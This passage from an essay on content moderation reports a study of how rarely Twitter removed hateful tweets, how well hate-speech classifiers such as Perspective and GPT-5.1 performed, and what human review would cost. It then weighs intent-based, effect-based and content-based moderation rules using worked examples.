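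On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The share was about 5% in Davidson and colleagues' keyword-based collection.

Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. The table covers the random samples in the eight languages. The annotators looked for scams and adult content in only a third of these tweets.

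| Kind of tweet | Number | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Violent hate | 60 | 20.0% |
| Other hate | 646 | 20.4% |
| Scams | 147 | 56.5% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |

The 20.4% total includes tweets that users deleted themselves, so Twitter itself removed fewer than one in five hateful tweets. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decision, make up only 8.6 percentage points of that total. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of the others, which suggests that posting hateful tweets had little to do with being suspended.

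Unclear cases don't explain the low removal rate, since Twitter removed 20.4% of the tweets that all three annotators had recognised as hateful and 21.3% of those that only one had. The comparison between violent and other hate is weaker because, with 60 violent tweets, the researchers could have detected only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. The five months also include Elon Musk's takeover of the company, although the old moderation team remained in place for roughly the first month.

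#### Why classifiers confuse the two

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could have done better. They scored classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.003, the share of tweets that were hateful. Perspective's identity attack score was the best available in all eight languages, but reached only 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.

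Offensive tweets were the largest source of error, making up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores. Most of the other false alarms were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling. The same errors appear in test collections, but hate is so rare on a real platform that even a small error rate on insults and swearing can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

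GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many others. Its instructions were to ignore merely offensive posts, but they defined hate more broadly than the annotators did. They included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks or the promotion of violence. Some of the model's false alarms may therefore have been correct under the definition it was given.

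#### The human review this implies

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding about them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so people could review those and ignore the rest. The number of tweets a team can review in a day is

$$N = \frac{M \times r \times h}{k}$$

where $M$ is the number of moderators, $r$ is how many tweets each one reads per hour, $h$ is the hours worked, and $k$ is how many people review each tweet. Tonneau and colleagues assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviewers per tweet, so 1,000 moderators could review about 267,000 tweets.

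That would be just enough to review the estimated 225,000 hateful tweets posted each day in the eight languages, if the software sent moderators no other tweets. But the top 3.2% of all tweets in those languages is roughly 3.1 million a day. Reviewing them would take nearly 12,000 moderators, and only about one tweet in 28 would be hateful.

Choosing which tweets to review by popularity as well as by score costs less. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or reposts in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of all such engagement. In the researchers' simulation, the number of moderators Twitter reported would have prevented about a quarter of people's exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, or 1.3% for English alone. By comparison, the maximum fine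 under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of global turnover.

These estimates assume that reviewers catch all the hate in the tweets they read. Trained annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.50, so real teams would miss some hate and remove some offensive tweets that the policy allows. The simulation leaves out these wrongful removals. It also measures exposure by engagement in the first ten minutes, which has already happened by the time a moderator could act. The benefit will be smaller if the tweets that spread later aren't the ones with the most early engagement.

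Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. The cost figures support this for English and German. For languages such as Turkish, where the best classifier barely worked, technical limits matter too. In every language, reviewers would spend most of their day separating attacks on protected groups from ordinary rudeness, so the guidelines for that judgement deserve more care than a severity scale for insults.

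### Judging the author or protecting the target

The main argument for rules based on intent is fairness to writers. People can't foresee every reading of what they write, and penalizing an innocent mistake seems unjust even when the mistake hurts. If reported offence were enough for removal, hostile readers could also silence anyone by claiming to be upset. Wang and colleagues note that coordinated groups can distort user reports.

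One argument for basing rules on effect is that a careless remark may hurt its target as much as a cruel one. Rules based on intent also reward excuses, because anyone can write "It was only a joke" and a moderator can rarely disprove it. According to the psychological research described earlier, people who are unsure of someone's intent tend to infer it from the harm. Moderators applying an intent-based rule may therefore punish whatever they find most hurtful and also accuse the author of malice.

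Rules about content avoid some of these difficulties. Moderators can apply a rule such as "Do not compare people to vermin over their religion" without establishing that the author meant to offend or that a reader was offended, and authors can check their drafts against it. Such rules still need exceptions for quotation and reclaimed slurs, so moderators must sometimes consider the author's purpose, but only when a post's wording already breaks a rule.

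When moderators review posts containing slurs, the results depend heavily on what they do when they can't tell a post's purpose. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 such posts are attacks and 200 are counterspeech or reclaimed uses, and that moderators can identify the purpose of only 60% of each kind. If they remove the unclear posts, they catch all 800 attacks but also delete 80 harmless posts. If they leave the unclear posts up, they delete nothing harmless but miss 320 attacks. Removing the unclear posts is the better policy unless deleting a harmless post is more than four times as bad as missing an attack.

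Now suppose the posts come from a forum for members of the insulted group, where 200 are attacks and 800 are harmless. Removing the unclear posts would delete 320 harmless ones to catch 80 attacks, so a default that protects group members on a general platform would mostly remove harmless posts in their own forum. A single company-wide rule such as Meta's, which lets moderators remove anything unclear, can't suit both places.

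The right default also depends on the consequence. Keeping an unclear post out of recommendations means fewer people read it, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest reducing visibility to limit exposure without silencing people. Closing an account harms the author far more, so it should require better evidence of intent to offend, such as repeated attacks after a warning.
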